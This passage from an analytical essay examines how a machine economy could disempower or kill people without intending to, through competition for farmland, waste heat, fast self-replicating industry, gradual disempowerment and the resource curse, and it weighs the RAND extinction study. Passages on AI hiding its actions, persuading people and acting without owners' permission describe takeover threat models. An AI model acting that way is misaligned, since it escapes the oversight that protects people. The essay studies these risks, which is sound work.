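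### A hectare of wheat or a hectare of panels

In the Darden School of Business paper *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Korinek treats people and intelligent machines as competitors for scarce resources. Land is one example, since the same hectare can grow food for people or hold solar panels that power machines. A rough calculation, using round figures close to recent world averages, shows when panels would pay better than crops, as they do in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario.

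A hectare of wheat yields about 3.5 tonnes a year, enough calories to feed about 14 people for that year, ignoring seed and waste. At $220 a tonne, the crop sells for $770. Solar panels on the same hectare generate about 0.7 gigawatt-hours a year. At $50 a megawatt-hour, that electricity sells for $35,000, or 45 times as much as the wheat.

However, most of this money pays for the panels. Half a megawatt of them costs about $350,000 to install, which comes to $25,000 a year over 25 years at 5 per cent interest, and upkeep adds perhaps $6,000. About $4,000 remains for the land. That is still five times what the wheat sells for, and the farmer has to pay for seed, fertiliser and diesel out of the wheat sales. But if electricity fetched only $40 a megawatt-hour, the panels would lose money and the land would stay in wheat.

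People could also respond by paying more for bread. If growing wheat costs $500 a hectare, a farmer could match the offer of $4,000 once wheat reached about $1,300 a tonne. The 250 kilograms that would feed one person for a year would then cost about $320, or just under 90 cents a day, instead of $55. Most people could afford this, but it would be a disaster for many of the roughly 800 million who live on less than $3 a day.

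A higher electricity price would do much more damage. At $120 a megawatt-hour, a solar operator could pay over $50,000 a year for the hectare. The wheat to feed one person would then cost more than $10 a day, about as much as a typical person in the world now has to live on. In this calculation, slightly more than doubling the electricity price makes affordable food unaffordable for billions of people.

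Such a price couldn't last while suitable land remained outside the farms, because competitors would build panels there for about $44 per megawatt-hour produced and bring the price back down. But energy buyers already take some crops from people. American distillers turn about a third of the country's maize into ethanol for cars, and many economists think this contributed to the jump in food prices in 2007 and 2008.

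### How much growth it would take to need all the farmland

The world has about 1.5 billion hectares of cropland. Solar panels covering all of it, at 0.7 gigawatt-hours a hectare, would generate about 1,050,000 terawatt-hours a year, more than 30 times the world's current electricity use. Data centres' demand would have to grow about 2,200-fold from its 2025 level of 485 terawatt-hours, or double about 11 times, before they needed that much electricity. Running every data centre on solar power today would take about 700,000 hectares, half the area of Northern Ireland.

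If demand doubled every four years, it would complete eleven doublings around 2070. If robots built power stations and more robots fast enough to double demand every year, it would get there in 2036.

Builders would have good reasons to use other places before cropland. Deserts and other barren land cover nearly twice the area of all cropland, and many deserts get more sun. It is easier to put a data centre or an automated factory in the Sahara, near its power supply, than to move a town there. Grazing land is cheap. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* notes that the price of a median American house buys over 400 acres (about 160 hectares) of pasture in Montana. Solar panels on roofs need no extra land, and floating panels could use some of the sea, although storms and salt make that more expensive.

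The factor of 2,200 is an illustration, not a forecast, because it assumes that panels never improve and that machines use no nuclear power, wind or sunlight collected in orbit. But developers already like farmland because it is flat and often close to roads and power lines, and mines and factories take up land too. Food prices would also rise long before all the farmland was gone.

Electricity could replace some of the lost crops. Companies already grow edible bacteria on hydrogen made with electricity. If a tenth of the electricity from a hectare of solar panels ended up as food energy, it would feed about 70 people, five times as many as a hectare of wheat. The process is expensive today, and although an economy with thousands of times more power could probably make it cheap, people would still need some way to pay for the food.

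### Living without wages

People can pay for food without earning a wage. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse while most people become much better off, because they will have income from investments and other sources. They wrote this for the blog of Mechanize, which works on automating jobs, so they have an interest in an optimistic conclusion. But Barnett had said in his earlier essay that he was not predicting starvation, since dividends, welfare payments and charity could support people whose wages had collapsed.

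In Hanson's model, people's incomes can rise rapidly while their wages fall towards nothing, if they keep a constant share of all capital. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) shows that owning some wealth can also partly protect a household without valuable skills.

A person would not need huge savings to pay for food from investment returns. A decent diet at $5 a day costs $1,825 a year, which is a 5 per cent return on $36,500. If rapid growth raised the return to 20 per cent, about $9,000 would be enough, as long as the law still protected the investment and food stayed at today's price.

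Feeding all 8.2 billion people at $5 a day would cost $15 trillion a year, or roughly an eighth of world output today. The cost would be little more than 1 per cent of output if output grew tenfold, and about a tenth of 1 per cent if it grew a hundredfold.

Food would become more expensive if land rents rose as they do in Barnett's equation. But with the exponents used above, the rent of all the world's land stays at a tenth of output, however high the rent per hectare climbs. Setting aside all the cropland to feed people would cost less than that. The share could grow if land proved harder to replace than it is in the equation, but for a long time any mass starvation would result from people not sharing wealth they had plenty of.

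Anyone who owned nothing would depend on that decision. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 per cent own no shares, according to Trammell's essay with Dwarkesh Patel. The poorer half of the population holds about half its wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. A cheap house produces nothing useful to an automated economy. Many of the fastest-growing AI companies are privately owned, so small savers can't easily buy into them.

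People in poor countries would be worse off. Their countries have caught up with rich ones by combining imported equipment with cheap labour, but Trammell, citing Korinek and Stiglitz, says this stops working when machines can replace the labour. Their governments would have few machines to tax, and much of the profit from those machines could leave the country if foreigners owned them. The government of a rich country could feed its own citizens and still let people elsewhere starve.

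Economists have suggested ways to spread the income that machines generate. Trammell argues that without a global, steeply progressive tax on capital, inequality would become extreme. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource whose returns go to everybody. Either would work even if human labour had no value, since the money comes from the machines.

In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, some countries ban the ownership of highly intelligent robots as a kind of slavery, and robots with legal rights pay only small dividends to the people who created or supported them. Most people would then have no stake in the machines' output, so a reform that sounds humane could remove what would have been their main source of income.

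Landowners would benefit from rising rents, at least at first. A farming family that could rent out its field for 500 times the old price would have no trouble buying food. Neighbours without land might struggle to buy it, and so might the family's own grandchildren if the family sold the field and spent the money.

### Signs of competition today

So far, AI has not caused wages to collapse in any country. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* explores how large its effects could be by 2030. In the most extreme scenario, output is 32 per cent higher and wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 per cent lower than they would be without AI, while wages in other occupations grow faster than they otherwise would. Office workers would feel a loss of that size, but their wages would still be far above subsistence.

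Competition for electricity is easier to see. Data centres used 22 per cent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, more than all its urban homes, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. In the eastern United States, the grid operator PJM holds auctions that set how much power stations are paid to be available when needed. That price rose about ninefold between the auctions for 2024–25 and 2025–26, and PJM's independent market monitor attributed the rise mainly to data centres. Household bills rose by much less, because this charge is a small part of them.

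Data centres now also compete with people for land and water in some places. Developers in northern Virginia have paid more than a million dollars an acre for data-centre sites, a price no farmer could match. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the water supply in 2021.

These cases are local, and none has caused hunger, but they show that data-centre companies can outbid households and farmers when supply is slow to grow. Offering more money doesn't always secure supply, though. For several years from 2021, Ireland's grid company refused to connect most new data centres around Dublin, even though their developers were willing to pay.

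## Heat, pollution and other physical by-products of machine growth

A data-centre company pays a farmer for his field, but it doesn't pay the neighbours who breathe the exhaust from its generators. Such uncompensated harm is called an external cost, and a much larger machine economy could cause it on a planetary scale. It could kill even rich people, such as the few robot owners who survive the famine in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario.

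### What people need and machines do not

People need oxygen, fresh water, food from living soil and a narrow range of temperatures. When the air is hot and humid enough, sweat stops evaporating and the body can no longer cool itself. Physiologists have often put the limit at a wet-bulb temperature (the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth) of 35 °C. Even a healthy person resting in the shade would probably die after several hours at that temperature.

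Machines tolerate much more. Chips in ordinary computers run at 60 or 70 °C, and metal lasts longer without oxygen and moisture. Hot weather makes power stations less efficient, but only slightly. The largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is

1 − (temperature of surroundings ÷ temperature of heat source)

with both temperatures in kelvin, which count from absolute zero. For steam at 800 kelvin and surroundings at 288 kelvin (15 °C, roughly Earth's average), the limit is 64 per cent. If the surroundings warmed by 12 degrees, it would fall to 62.5 per cent. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, cite research suggesting that the same 12 degrees could make large parts of Earth uninhabitable for humans and other placental mammals.

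Machines share some needs with people. Many data centres use fresh water for cooling, and chip factories need far purer air and water than people do. But a factory can clean its own air and water indoors. People could also live in sealed, cooled buildings, though it would be expensive to house and feed eight billion people that way.

Atmospheric oxygen is fairly safe, although Critch lists it among the things the production web might use up. The atmosphere contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen, and burning all the fossil fuel that people could plausibly extract would use a few per cent at most. People can live with much less oxygen than there is at sea level. In La Rinconada, a mining town 5,100 metres up in Peru, they live on little more than half as much. Farmland and fresh water would run short much sooner, and a large enough economy would also make Earth too hot for people.

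### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat. A computer turns its electricity into heat almost at once, and a lorry's fuel warms the engine, the brakes and the air. Balbi and Lingam, an astrophysicist and an astrobiologist, average the world's energy use in 2022, about 180,000 terawatt-hours, over the planet's surface. That is 20.5 terawatts over 510 million square kilometres, or 0.04 watts per square metre. The greenhouse gases people have added trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, almost 70 times as much.

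A simple rule gives the eventual warming in degrees:

warming ≈ added heat in watts per square metre ÷ 1.2

Added heat warms Earth until the planet sends enough extra energy into space to balance it. Each degree Celsius of surface warming increases the energy sent into space by about 1.2 watts per square metre. This is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's best estimate from its 2021 assessment, with a wide range of about 0.5 to 1.8.

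By this rule, today's waste heat warms the world by about 0.03 degrees. If energy use rose a hundredfold, waste heat would reach 4 watts per square metre and the warming about 3.4 degrees. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would trap about as much heat, 3.9 watts per square metre, and the panel's best estimate is that this would cause 3 degrees of warming. The oceans would delay part of the warming for decades or longer.

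Balbi and Lingam use a different formula:

ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q/[(1 − A)S])^¼ − 1

ΔT is the warming and T₀ is the starting temperature, 288 kelvin. Q is the added heat, S is the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre) and A is the share that Earth reflects, about 0.3. The formula gives only 1.2 degrees of warming for a hundredfold rise in energy use, but it leaves out climate feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea. Balbi and Lingam accept that the formula probably underestimates the warming for this reason.

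They also collect estimates of how much warming would be dangerous. The table shows how far energy use would have to rise to cause that much warming.

| Warming | Possible effect | Rise in energy use, with feedbacks | Rise, without feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 degrees | Collapse of biodiversity worldwide | 180-fold | 510-fold |
| 12 degrees | Large areas too hot for people | 360-fold | 1,050-fold |
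| 42 degrees | Loss of the oceans to space begins | (rule no longer valid) | 4,300-fold |

The column with feedbacks uses the 1.2 rule, which becomes unreliable beyond a few degrees, so the 360-fold figure is rough. Even if it were wrong by a factor of two, an exponentially growing economy would reach the limit only one doubling time earlier or later.

### Why the source of the energy matters

An economy that grew by burning fossil fuels would overheat the planet with carbon dioxide long before its waste heat mattered. If people and machines burned these fuels at ten times today's rate, the carbon dioxide in the air would double in roughly 20 years. Waste heat would become the main problem only if the economy stopped burning fossil fuels or captured the carbon.

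Nuclear power releases heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. A typical reactor turns a third of its heat into electricity and releases the rest, and the electricity becomes heat when it is used. Each unit of electricity therefore adds about three units of heat. A fusion plant with steam turbines would do much the same. Solar panels in orbit could send power down as microwaves and leave most of their waste heat in space, but the beam would still bring in energy that would otherwise have missed Earth.

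Solar panels on the ground use sunlight that has already arrived, most of which would have warmed the ground anyway. They add heat only because they are usually darker than whatever they cover and so reflect less light back into space. Balbi and Lingam calculate that this adds at most 0.3 units of heat for each unit of power, but they assume panels that turn all the light they absorb into useful energy. Real panels convert about a fifth of the light that falls on them. For these, the added heat per unit of electricity is roughly

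(share of light the ground reflects − share the panel reflects) ÷ panel efficiency

The estimates below assume panels that reflect 10 per cent of the light and convert 20 per cent.

| Source of electricity | Units of heat added per unit of electricity |
|---|---|
| Fission, or fusion with steam turbines | about 3 |
| Panels in orbit | a little over 1 |
| Panels on bright desert (reflects 35%) | about 1.25 |
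| Panels on farmland (reflects 20%) | about 0.5 |
| Panels on the sea (reflects 6%) | none |

Ground-based solar power therefore adds much less heat than nuclear power, but today's panels in a bright desert would add about as much as power from orbit. Moving the panels to the desert would protect the farms but cause more warming. Panels twice as efficient would halve the added heat.

Ground-based solar power would also run out of land first. At 0.7 gigawatt-hours a hectare, the figure used in the earlier comparison with wheat, supplying a hundred times today's energy use would take about 26 billion hectares of panels, and Earth has only 15 billion hectares of land. A solar-powered machine economy would therefore threaten people mainly by taking land, while one that ran on fusion or orbital power could overheat the planet without taking most of the farmland.

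### How fast machines could build machines

Energy use has grown by about 2 per cent a year since the industrial revolution. At that rate, a hundredfold rise takes more than two centuries, which leaves plenty of time to respond. The danger is much more urgent if machines can build more machines without human workers.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast such an economy could grow. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses United States government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, along with data on their equipment and buildings. He replaces the workers with robots and computer chips. He then looks for the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together without any of them running short of supplies, using a method from the mathematician John von Neumann. For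 a single industry that makes its own equipment, the calculation would be

growth rate = new equipment per year, beyond replacements ÷ equipment already in use

If such an industry had $100 million of equipment and added another $100 million a year, it would double in a year. Binder estimates that the whole economy would also double in about a year. Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories would have no workers, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce instead of investing it.

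Construction delays would lengthen Binder's doubling time, but it would stay well under two years. It would be 20 months if people consumed half of the output, and close to two years without fossil fuels. Growth would start more slowly because few of the necessary robots and machine tools exist. In his model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and then two more to double again.

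All this assumes AI that can do any human cognitive job at a competitive price, and Binder says that current systems are not close. He argues that such an AI could also operate robots, since some remote jobs already require real-time control and spatial reasoning. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues instead that physical work is much harder to automate. In its numerical example, computers take over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after 92. But this 80-year gap depends on assuming that physical work needs ten million times as much computing as cognitive work and that computing grows by only about 22 per cent a year. If computing doubled every year instead, the gap would be 23 years.

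Robot production is still small. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but most of the robots were for research and marketing. Production of robot arms, which do useful factory work, had reached 570,000 a year and was doubling every eight years. The current supply of precision gears for robot joints would limit humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, provided that gear production expanded aggressively. The world has more than three billion workers, so even that would be a small addition to the workforce.

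Denain and Rivière mostly set aside robots that build robots. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) distinguishes this "replicative" growth from ordinary manufacturing, and calculates that androids would have to increase by 73.5 per cent a year, doubling about every 15 months for 25 years, to match human numbers by 2050. This is roughly as fast as Binder's economy grows with construction delays included. However, productive robots could matter economically long before they outnumbered people, and excavators and robot arms don't count as androids.

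Some researchers expect even faster growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests, based on how soon robots would earn back their cost, that their effective number could double within months. It also cites organisms that copy themselves quickly, such as duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in less than 48 hours. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, also use biology as a guide to how fast machines might eventually reproduce. One reader objected that machines might beat biology, since evolution has no reason to have found the fastest possible design. But duckweed floats in its raw materials and grows its own parts, whereas a robot factory needs mines, smelters and chip plants. Binder's figures are better evidence of how fast machines could multiply until someone builds one as self-contained as a plant.

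The table turns growth rates into the years that energy use would need to reach the levels discussed above.

| Growth in energy use | 100-fold | 360-fold | 4,300-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 463 years | 592 years | 841 years |
| 2% a year | 233 years | 297 years | 422 years |
| Doubling every four years | 27 years | 34 years | 48 years |
| Doubling every year | 7 years | 8.5 years | 12 years |

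If the world's energy use followed Binder's timetable for electricity, doubling first in four years, then in two, then every year, it would rise a hundredfold in about 11 years. Energy use could grow more slowly than output if machines became more efficient. At some point it would also be cheaper to build in space than on a crowded, overheated planet, and Balbi and Lingam consider this one way a civilisation might avoid the limit. A civilisation could also stop growing or reflect some sunlight away. To cancel 4 watts of heat per square metre, it would have to reflect less than 2 per cent of the sunlight that Earth now absorbs.

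### Would machines remake the environment?

The machines' designers could predict waste heat and try to limit it. Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who organises the research programme AI Safety Camp, argue that other side effects would escape control. They call their argument "substrate needs convergence", where the substrate is the material a system is made of, such as a computer's silicon and metal.

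The argument starts with artificial machinery that can maintain and rebuild itself without people. Its parts will vary, because materials have flaws, components wear out and software changes as it learns. Some variants will happen to change their surroundings in ways that help them last or multiply. For example, a factory that dries the air around it might rust more slowly and stay in use longer than its neighbours. A control system could look for harmful changes like this, but it could never model every effect of so much machinery on its surroundings. Over time, therefore, air, water and temperatures would drift towards conditions that suit the machines, whatever their designers wanted, and those conditions could kill people.

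One objection from information theory is that selection needs variation, and computers can make copying errors as rare as their designers like. If a system keeps three copies of each piece of data and goes with the majority, an error rate of one in a million falls to about three in a trillion. More copies reduce it further. This redundancy protects the software, but machines can still come to differ when a pump leaks or one of them learns something new. Landry and Ellen's argument requires only that such differences affect which machines survive.

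Their argument is weaker on timing, because it gives no rate for the drift. Others in AI safety have suggested that the drift might be inevitable but slow enough to live with. In the earlier example of agents that don't ask their owners' permission, a 10 per cent advantage took 50 rounds of copying to raise their share from half to 99 per cent. If factories last 20 years and each round replaces them once, 50 rounds would take a thousand years. For the drift to go that far, people would have to miss or ignore the changes for most of that time.

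Controlling conditions in a small space is also usually cheaper than controlling them across a planet. People heat their houses, and chip makers filter the air inside a single building. A factory could dry its indoor air and get the same protection from rust at far lower cost than by drying the atmosphere. Landry and Ellen plausibly explain why side effects might build up unnoticed, but they haven't shown that these effects would together make the planet uninhabitable, or that this would happen before ordinary growth did more damage.

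### From mass death to extinction

Even 12 degrees of warming would leave some places cool enough for people. A disaster that killed 99.99 per cent of the world's population would still leave about 820,000 survivors, and a few thousand people might be enough for the species to recover. Fewer than 4,000 would remain only if more than 99.99995 per cent died. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe must kill virtually everyone across all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. People must also either fail to learn about the threat or fail to respond in time.

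Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, led a 2025 study of whether AI could cause human extinction, which he describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to disprove it by examining scenarios involving nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet.

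The team found no plausible way for nuclear weapons to kill everyone, even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. They couldn't rule out extinction from a combination of engineered diseases, but the AI would have to hunt down communities that had isolated themselves. Deliberately heating the planet looked more dangerous. People could survive ordinary climate change by moving towards the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer says a few hundred million tonnes of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

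In all of these cases, the AI would need to aim to cause extinction, control key physical systems, persuade people and hide its actions, and keep running without human maintenance. Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios "could happen by accident". The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion that extinction would not be plausible unless someone intended it.

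This is good evidence against a sudden accidental extinction by any of these three means. It is much weaker evidence against extinction through slow damage from an economy, because the team asked whether an AI could succeed if it tried to kill everyone, and did not study waste heat, the loss of farmland or decades of industrial growth. Two of their four requirements also matter less in that case. An AI would have to hide a plot because people would stop it, but nobody needs to hide pollution from people who have lost the power to prevent it. A by-product that spread everywhere could also reach isolated communities without anyone aiming it at them.

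Industrial greenhouse gases are one way this might happen. Chip factories use some of them to etch silicon and clean equipment, and aluminium smelters give off others. Industry now releases roughly 30,000 tonnes a year of the longest-lived ones. If it grew a thousandfold and leaked at the same rate, it would release 30 million tonnes a year, or 300 million tonnes in a decade. At today's mix of gases, that would trap roughly as much heat as a doubling of carbon dioxide, so Vermeer's team presumably had more potent gases in mind. It would still be a planetary disaster that nobody intended, and it would get worse with every year of growth. Chip makers can already destroy most of these gases before they escape, so the disaster would also depend on nobody insisting that they do.

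Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that once people had permanently lost control, an AI system would be in no hurry and could use methods too slow for the RAND scenarios. The Observatory has a hostile AI in mind, but unplanned damage could also continue for centuries. If a population halved every 25 years, it would take more than 500 years to fall from eight billion to a few thousand. The damage would have to continue all that time, while people could adapt, move or regain some control.

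The RAND team warned that a much smaller human population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, according to passages quoted by The Sociable. The cool regions near the poles would shelter fewer survivors if data centres had also moved there, since cold air makes computers cheaper to run. But if the machines still depended on people for repairs, mass death would also halt the machines' growth.

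Waste heat would cause human extinction only if five conditions all held, which is a fair reason for scepticism. Machines must become able to expand without people; energy use must then rise several hundredfold; most of that growth must happen on Earth, with power from something other than solar panels on the ground; nobody must block enough sunlight to compensate; and the heat must reach even the last survivors in polar shelters. If each condition had an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be 33 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it would be 3 per cent. Nobody has good estimates for any of them, and the last looks especially doubtful, because a few thousand people need very little food, energy or space. But heat is only one possible route to extinction, and people who found refuge from it would still need clean water and land to grow food.

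## Governments and institutions that no longer depend on people

Governments could prevent much of this harm, for example by limiting pollution or taxing machines to pay for everyone's food, so an account of unintended extinction has to explain why they wouldn't. Jan Kulveit and colleagues offer the most developed explanation in "Gradual Disempowerment" (January 2025). They argue that states, markets and culture serve people partly because they can't run without them. As AI systems took over the work, people would lose the protection of being needed.

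### Why states, markets and culture serve people

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep governments and other institutions working in their favour. First, people vote, choose what to buy and complain when things go wrong. Second, they supply the labour and thought that institutions need, which protects them even when they have no vote. A king who wanted an army had to keep enough peasants alive to fill it, even if he didn't care about them. This second protection is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

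Firms pay people because they need workers, and they make what people want because people spend their wages on it. If machines do the work, those wages disappear, along with much of the spending. Firms then earn more by serving whoever still has money, including other automated firms. Some companies already profit from products that harm their customers, and AI could make them better at it.

States need taxpayers. More than four-fifths of the United States government's revenue comes from individual income tax and payroll taxes, most of it on wages, so the government has a financial reason to keep Americans healthy, educated and in work. States also need officials, police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. In Leipzig in October 1989, East German security forces let some 70,000 demonstrators march instead of shooting at them, and the regime fell soon afterwards. Automated police would not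 hold back in this way unless someone had designed them to.

Culture depends on people because they write the songs, news and arguments, and because an idea spreads only if people take it up. Ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out with them. If AI systems wrote most of what people read, and increasingly read each other's work, ideas that did people no good could spread. This might eventually affect human survival. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, the moral case for preserving humans has little political force by the time the farms disappear.

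When people lose influence over one system, such as the economy, they become more likely to lose it over others, such as government and culture. Rich companies can pay for political campaigns, friendly politicians can pass laws that make the companies richer, and both can influence what the public believes. In 2025, investors and executives from the AI industry put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, an American political fund that opposes strict AI laws. Using one system to repair another is also risky. For example, a state strong enough to control every AI company and provide everyone's income would have little to fear from the people who depend on its payments.

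*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes that AI systems operate through a special kind of company, takes a more relaxed view. It argues that the remedies for disempowerment are political, because people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. People would still have these legal powers, but it is disputed whether a government would keep obeying voters who no longer paid for it or staffed it.

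### Evidence from oil-rich states

Some governments already get most of their income without taxing their people's work. Many political scientists believe that countries rich in oil or minerals tend to become less free and less developed, a pattern called the "resource curse". According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the reasoning is that rulers who can sell oil rely less on a productive, educated population, so they have less reason to provide schools or individual freedoms. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version the "intelligence curse".

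DeMeritt and Young (2013) extended this reasoning to violence. They argued that a government loses less by repressing its citizens if it doesn't rely on them for revenue. They compared many countries and found that states relying on oil committed more violations of personal integrity rights, which include freedom from torture and political killing. The result held for each measure of oil wealth and repression that they tried.

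Ross's review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer and increases some types of corruption. It also linked oil to the outbreak of violent conflict in poor and middle-income countries under certain conditions. His 2012 book, *The Oil Curse*, reported that oil states were about 50 per cent more likely than other states to have autocratic rulers and more than twice as likely to have civil wars.

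These comparisons could mislead if oil-rich countries differ from others in ways that have nothing to do with oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2008), and found that dependence on oil and minerals did not undermine democracy. Lall later challenged this result using a method that fills gaps in the data with several plausible values instead of leaving out countries and years with missing figures. He found harm to democracy, but only after governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s and took control of the income.

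Private companies now collect most of the income from AI. A government that nationalised them, or lived on taxes from them, would look more like an oil state. *Position* (2026) proposes a "token tax" on the use of AI models and urges governments to introduce it before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The tax could pay for a great deal of food, but it would also free the government from depending on workers, so people would need a claim on the money that later governments couldn't easily cancel.

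Strong institutions seem to limit the damage oil wealth does to democracy. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) pooled the existing studies and found a "nontrivial negative association" between oil and democracy that varied a lot by region and institutions. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares 12 countries with weighted averages of similar countries that had no oil shock. In most of the 12, democracy suffered in the long run, but countries that were already highly democratic escaped the damage. Norway, for example, put its oil money into a public fund now worth roughly $2 trillion. Some of the harm may also be reversible, since democracy scores rose in a group of 36 oil producers after their output peaked.

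Autocrats with oil don't necessarily neglect their people's health either. Life expectancy is around 79 in Saudi Arabia and 80 in Oman, about the same as in the United States. In Equatorial Guinea it is about 64, no better than in neighbouring Cameroon, where output per person is roughly a quarter as large. Oil money leaves rulers free to be generous or not, but none of them has let most of the population die.

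Oil states still need people, however, so they are an imperfect guide to a machine economy. In 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut off most of the Shah's income, which helped to bring him down. A ruler with automated oilfields and an automated army would be much harder to remove. On the other hand, feeding everyone would cost a rich machine economy very little.

### From lost influence to lost lives

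Kulveit and colleagues call permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe, a term that includes the lasting loss of humanity's potential even if everyone survives. They compare extreme disempowerment to the life of cattle on an industrial farm. But farmers feed cattle because they profit from them. If people had no economic use, whoever fed them would need another reason, such as law, habit or affection.

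The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, accepts that a future outside human control needn't mean doom, but thinks a good outcome would be very hard to arrange and would not happen by default. Even so, people could have no influence over elections or courts for a century and still have enough food to survive.

If people had lost their influence over government and the economy was also taking farmland or poisoning water, a government could let them die without intending to, by ignoring the problem. The British authorities did this for much of 1943 while people starved in Bengal. Amartya Sen has pointed out that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine. Governments facing elections have fed people who paid almost no tax and whose labour was worth little, which is evidence that votes can protect people whom the economy doesn't need. It also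 suggests that the danger would become acute only when elections stopped working.

Rulers might also kill on purpose. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models when a government would do this. It predicts that mass killings are most likely where natural resources bring in a lot of money, society is polarised, institutions constrain how that money is shared, and workers produce little. Data on countries and ethnic groups supported the predicted role of oil, gas and diamonds.

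Rulers can have a financial reason not to kill people whose work they profit from. As a simplified example, suppose a ruling group and a rival group of equal size share oil income of $5,000 a person, and each ruler also earns $6,000 from the rivals' work. If the rulers killed all their rivals, each would gain $5,000 in oil income but lose the $6,000, and so end up poorer. If machines did the rivals' work instead, the rulers would no longer have a financial reason to spare them.

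A government that expects to become rich from AI might use violence against possible rebels before the wealth arrives, while it still needs human soldiers. According to *Oil discoveries, civil war, and preventive state repression*, governments that expect new oil wealth become more repressive between discovering the oil and getting access to it, as they try to remove possible rebels while they can.

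Even so, this research is about one group of people killing another, and the killers survive. It shows how disempowerment might lead to mass death, but human extinction would need some further cause that also killed the rulers.

### Falling births

Humanity could also die out without anyone being killed, if people stopped having enough children. Critch and Tsimerman set this route aside because it is slower than killing and so arguably less urgent. A machine economy might lower birth rates. Rising land prices would make family homes more expensive, parents without wages might not feel able to support children, and some people might prefer an AI companion to a human partner.

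The speed of the decline depends on how many children each woman has:

size of next generation ÷ size of this generation ≈ births per woman ÷ 2.1

The figure of 2.1 allows for children who die before adulthood and for the slightly larger number of boys born. South Korea had about 0.75 births per woman in 2024. If the whole world stayed at that level, each generation would be a little over a third as large as the one before. The population would take about 14 generations, or more than 400 years, to fall from 8.2 billion to 4,000. At 1.5 births per woman, the same fall would take about 1,300 years. If births stopped completely, the last people would die within about 120 years.

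Birth rates would have to stay low in every group for all that time. The Amish, a Christian community in North America who avoid much modern technology, number about 400,000 and double roughly every 20 years. At that rate there would be 400 million of them in two centuries. A machine economy could still stop their growth by taking the land they need. But falling births alone are unlikely to cause extinction as long as even a few such groups can support themselves. Cheap childcare by robots might also lead people to have more children.

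### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios of this kind are implausible because they leave out how societies react. He criticises the accounts of Kulveit and colleagues and of Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes smaller harms that accumulate until society collapses. He says both accounts include only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss makes the next one easier, and ignore feedback in which harm provokes a response that reduces it.

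He considers both accounts too deterministic about technology. Borrowing an image from the historian Alex Roland, he says that a new invention opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it. Their decision depends on what they believe about the invention, whether or not those beliefs are true. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A widely believed prediction that AI will make people powerless could instead turn out false, if it leads them to prevent that outcome.

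People can also organise. Jedlička recalls the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. He imagines future politics divided between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and wealth depend on AI, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their work or independence to it. The people losing out this time include many skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers were.

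Resistance can slow a technology for decades even when the rioters are defeated, but only one of the two historical cases had that result. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the new textile machines spread anyway. Some of the Swing rioters were also hanged or transported to Australia, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale.

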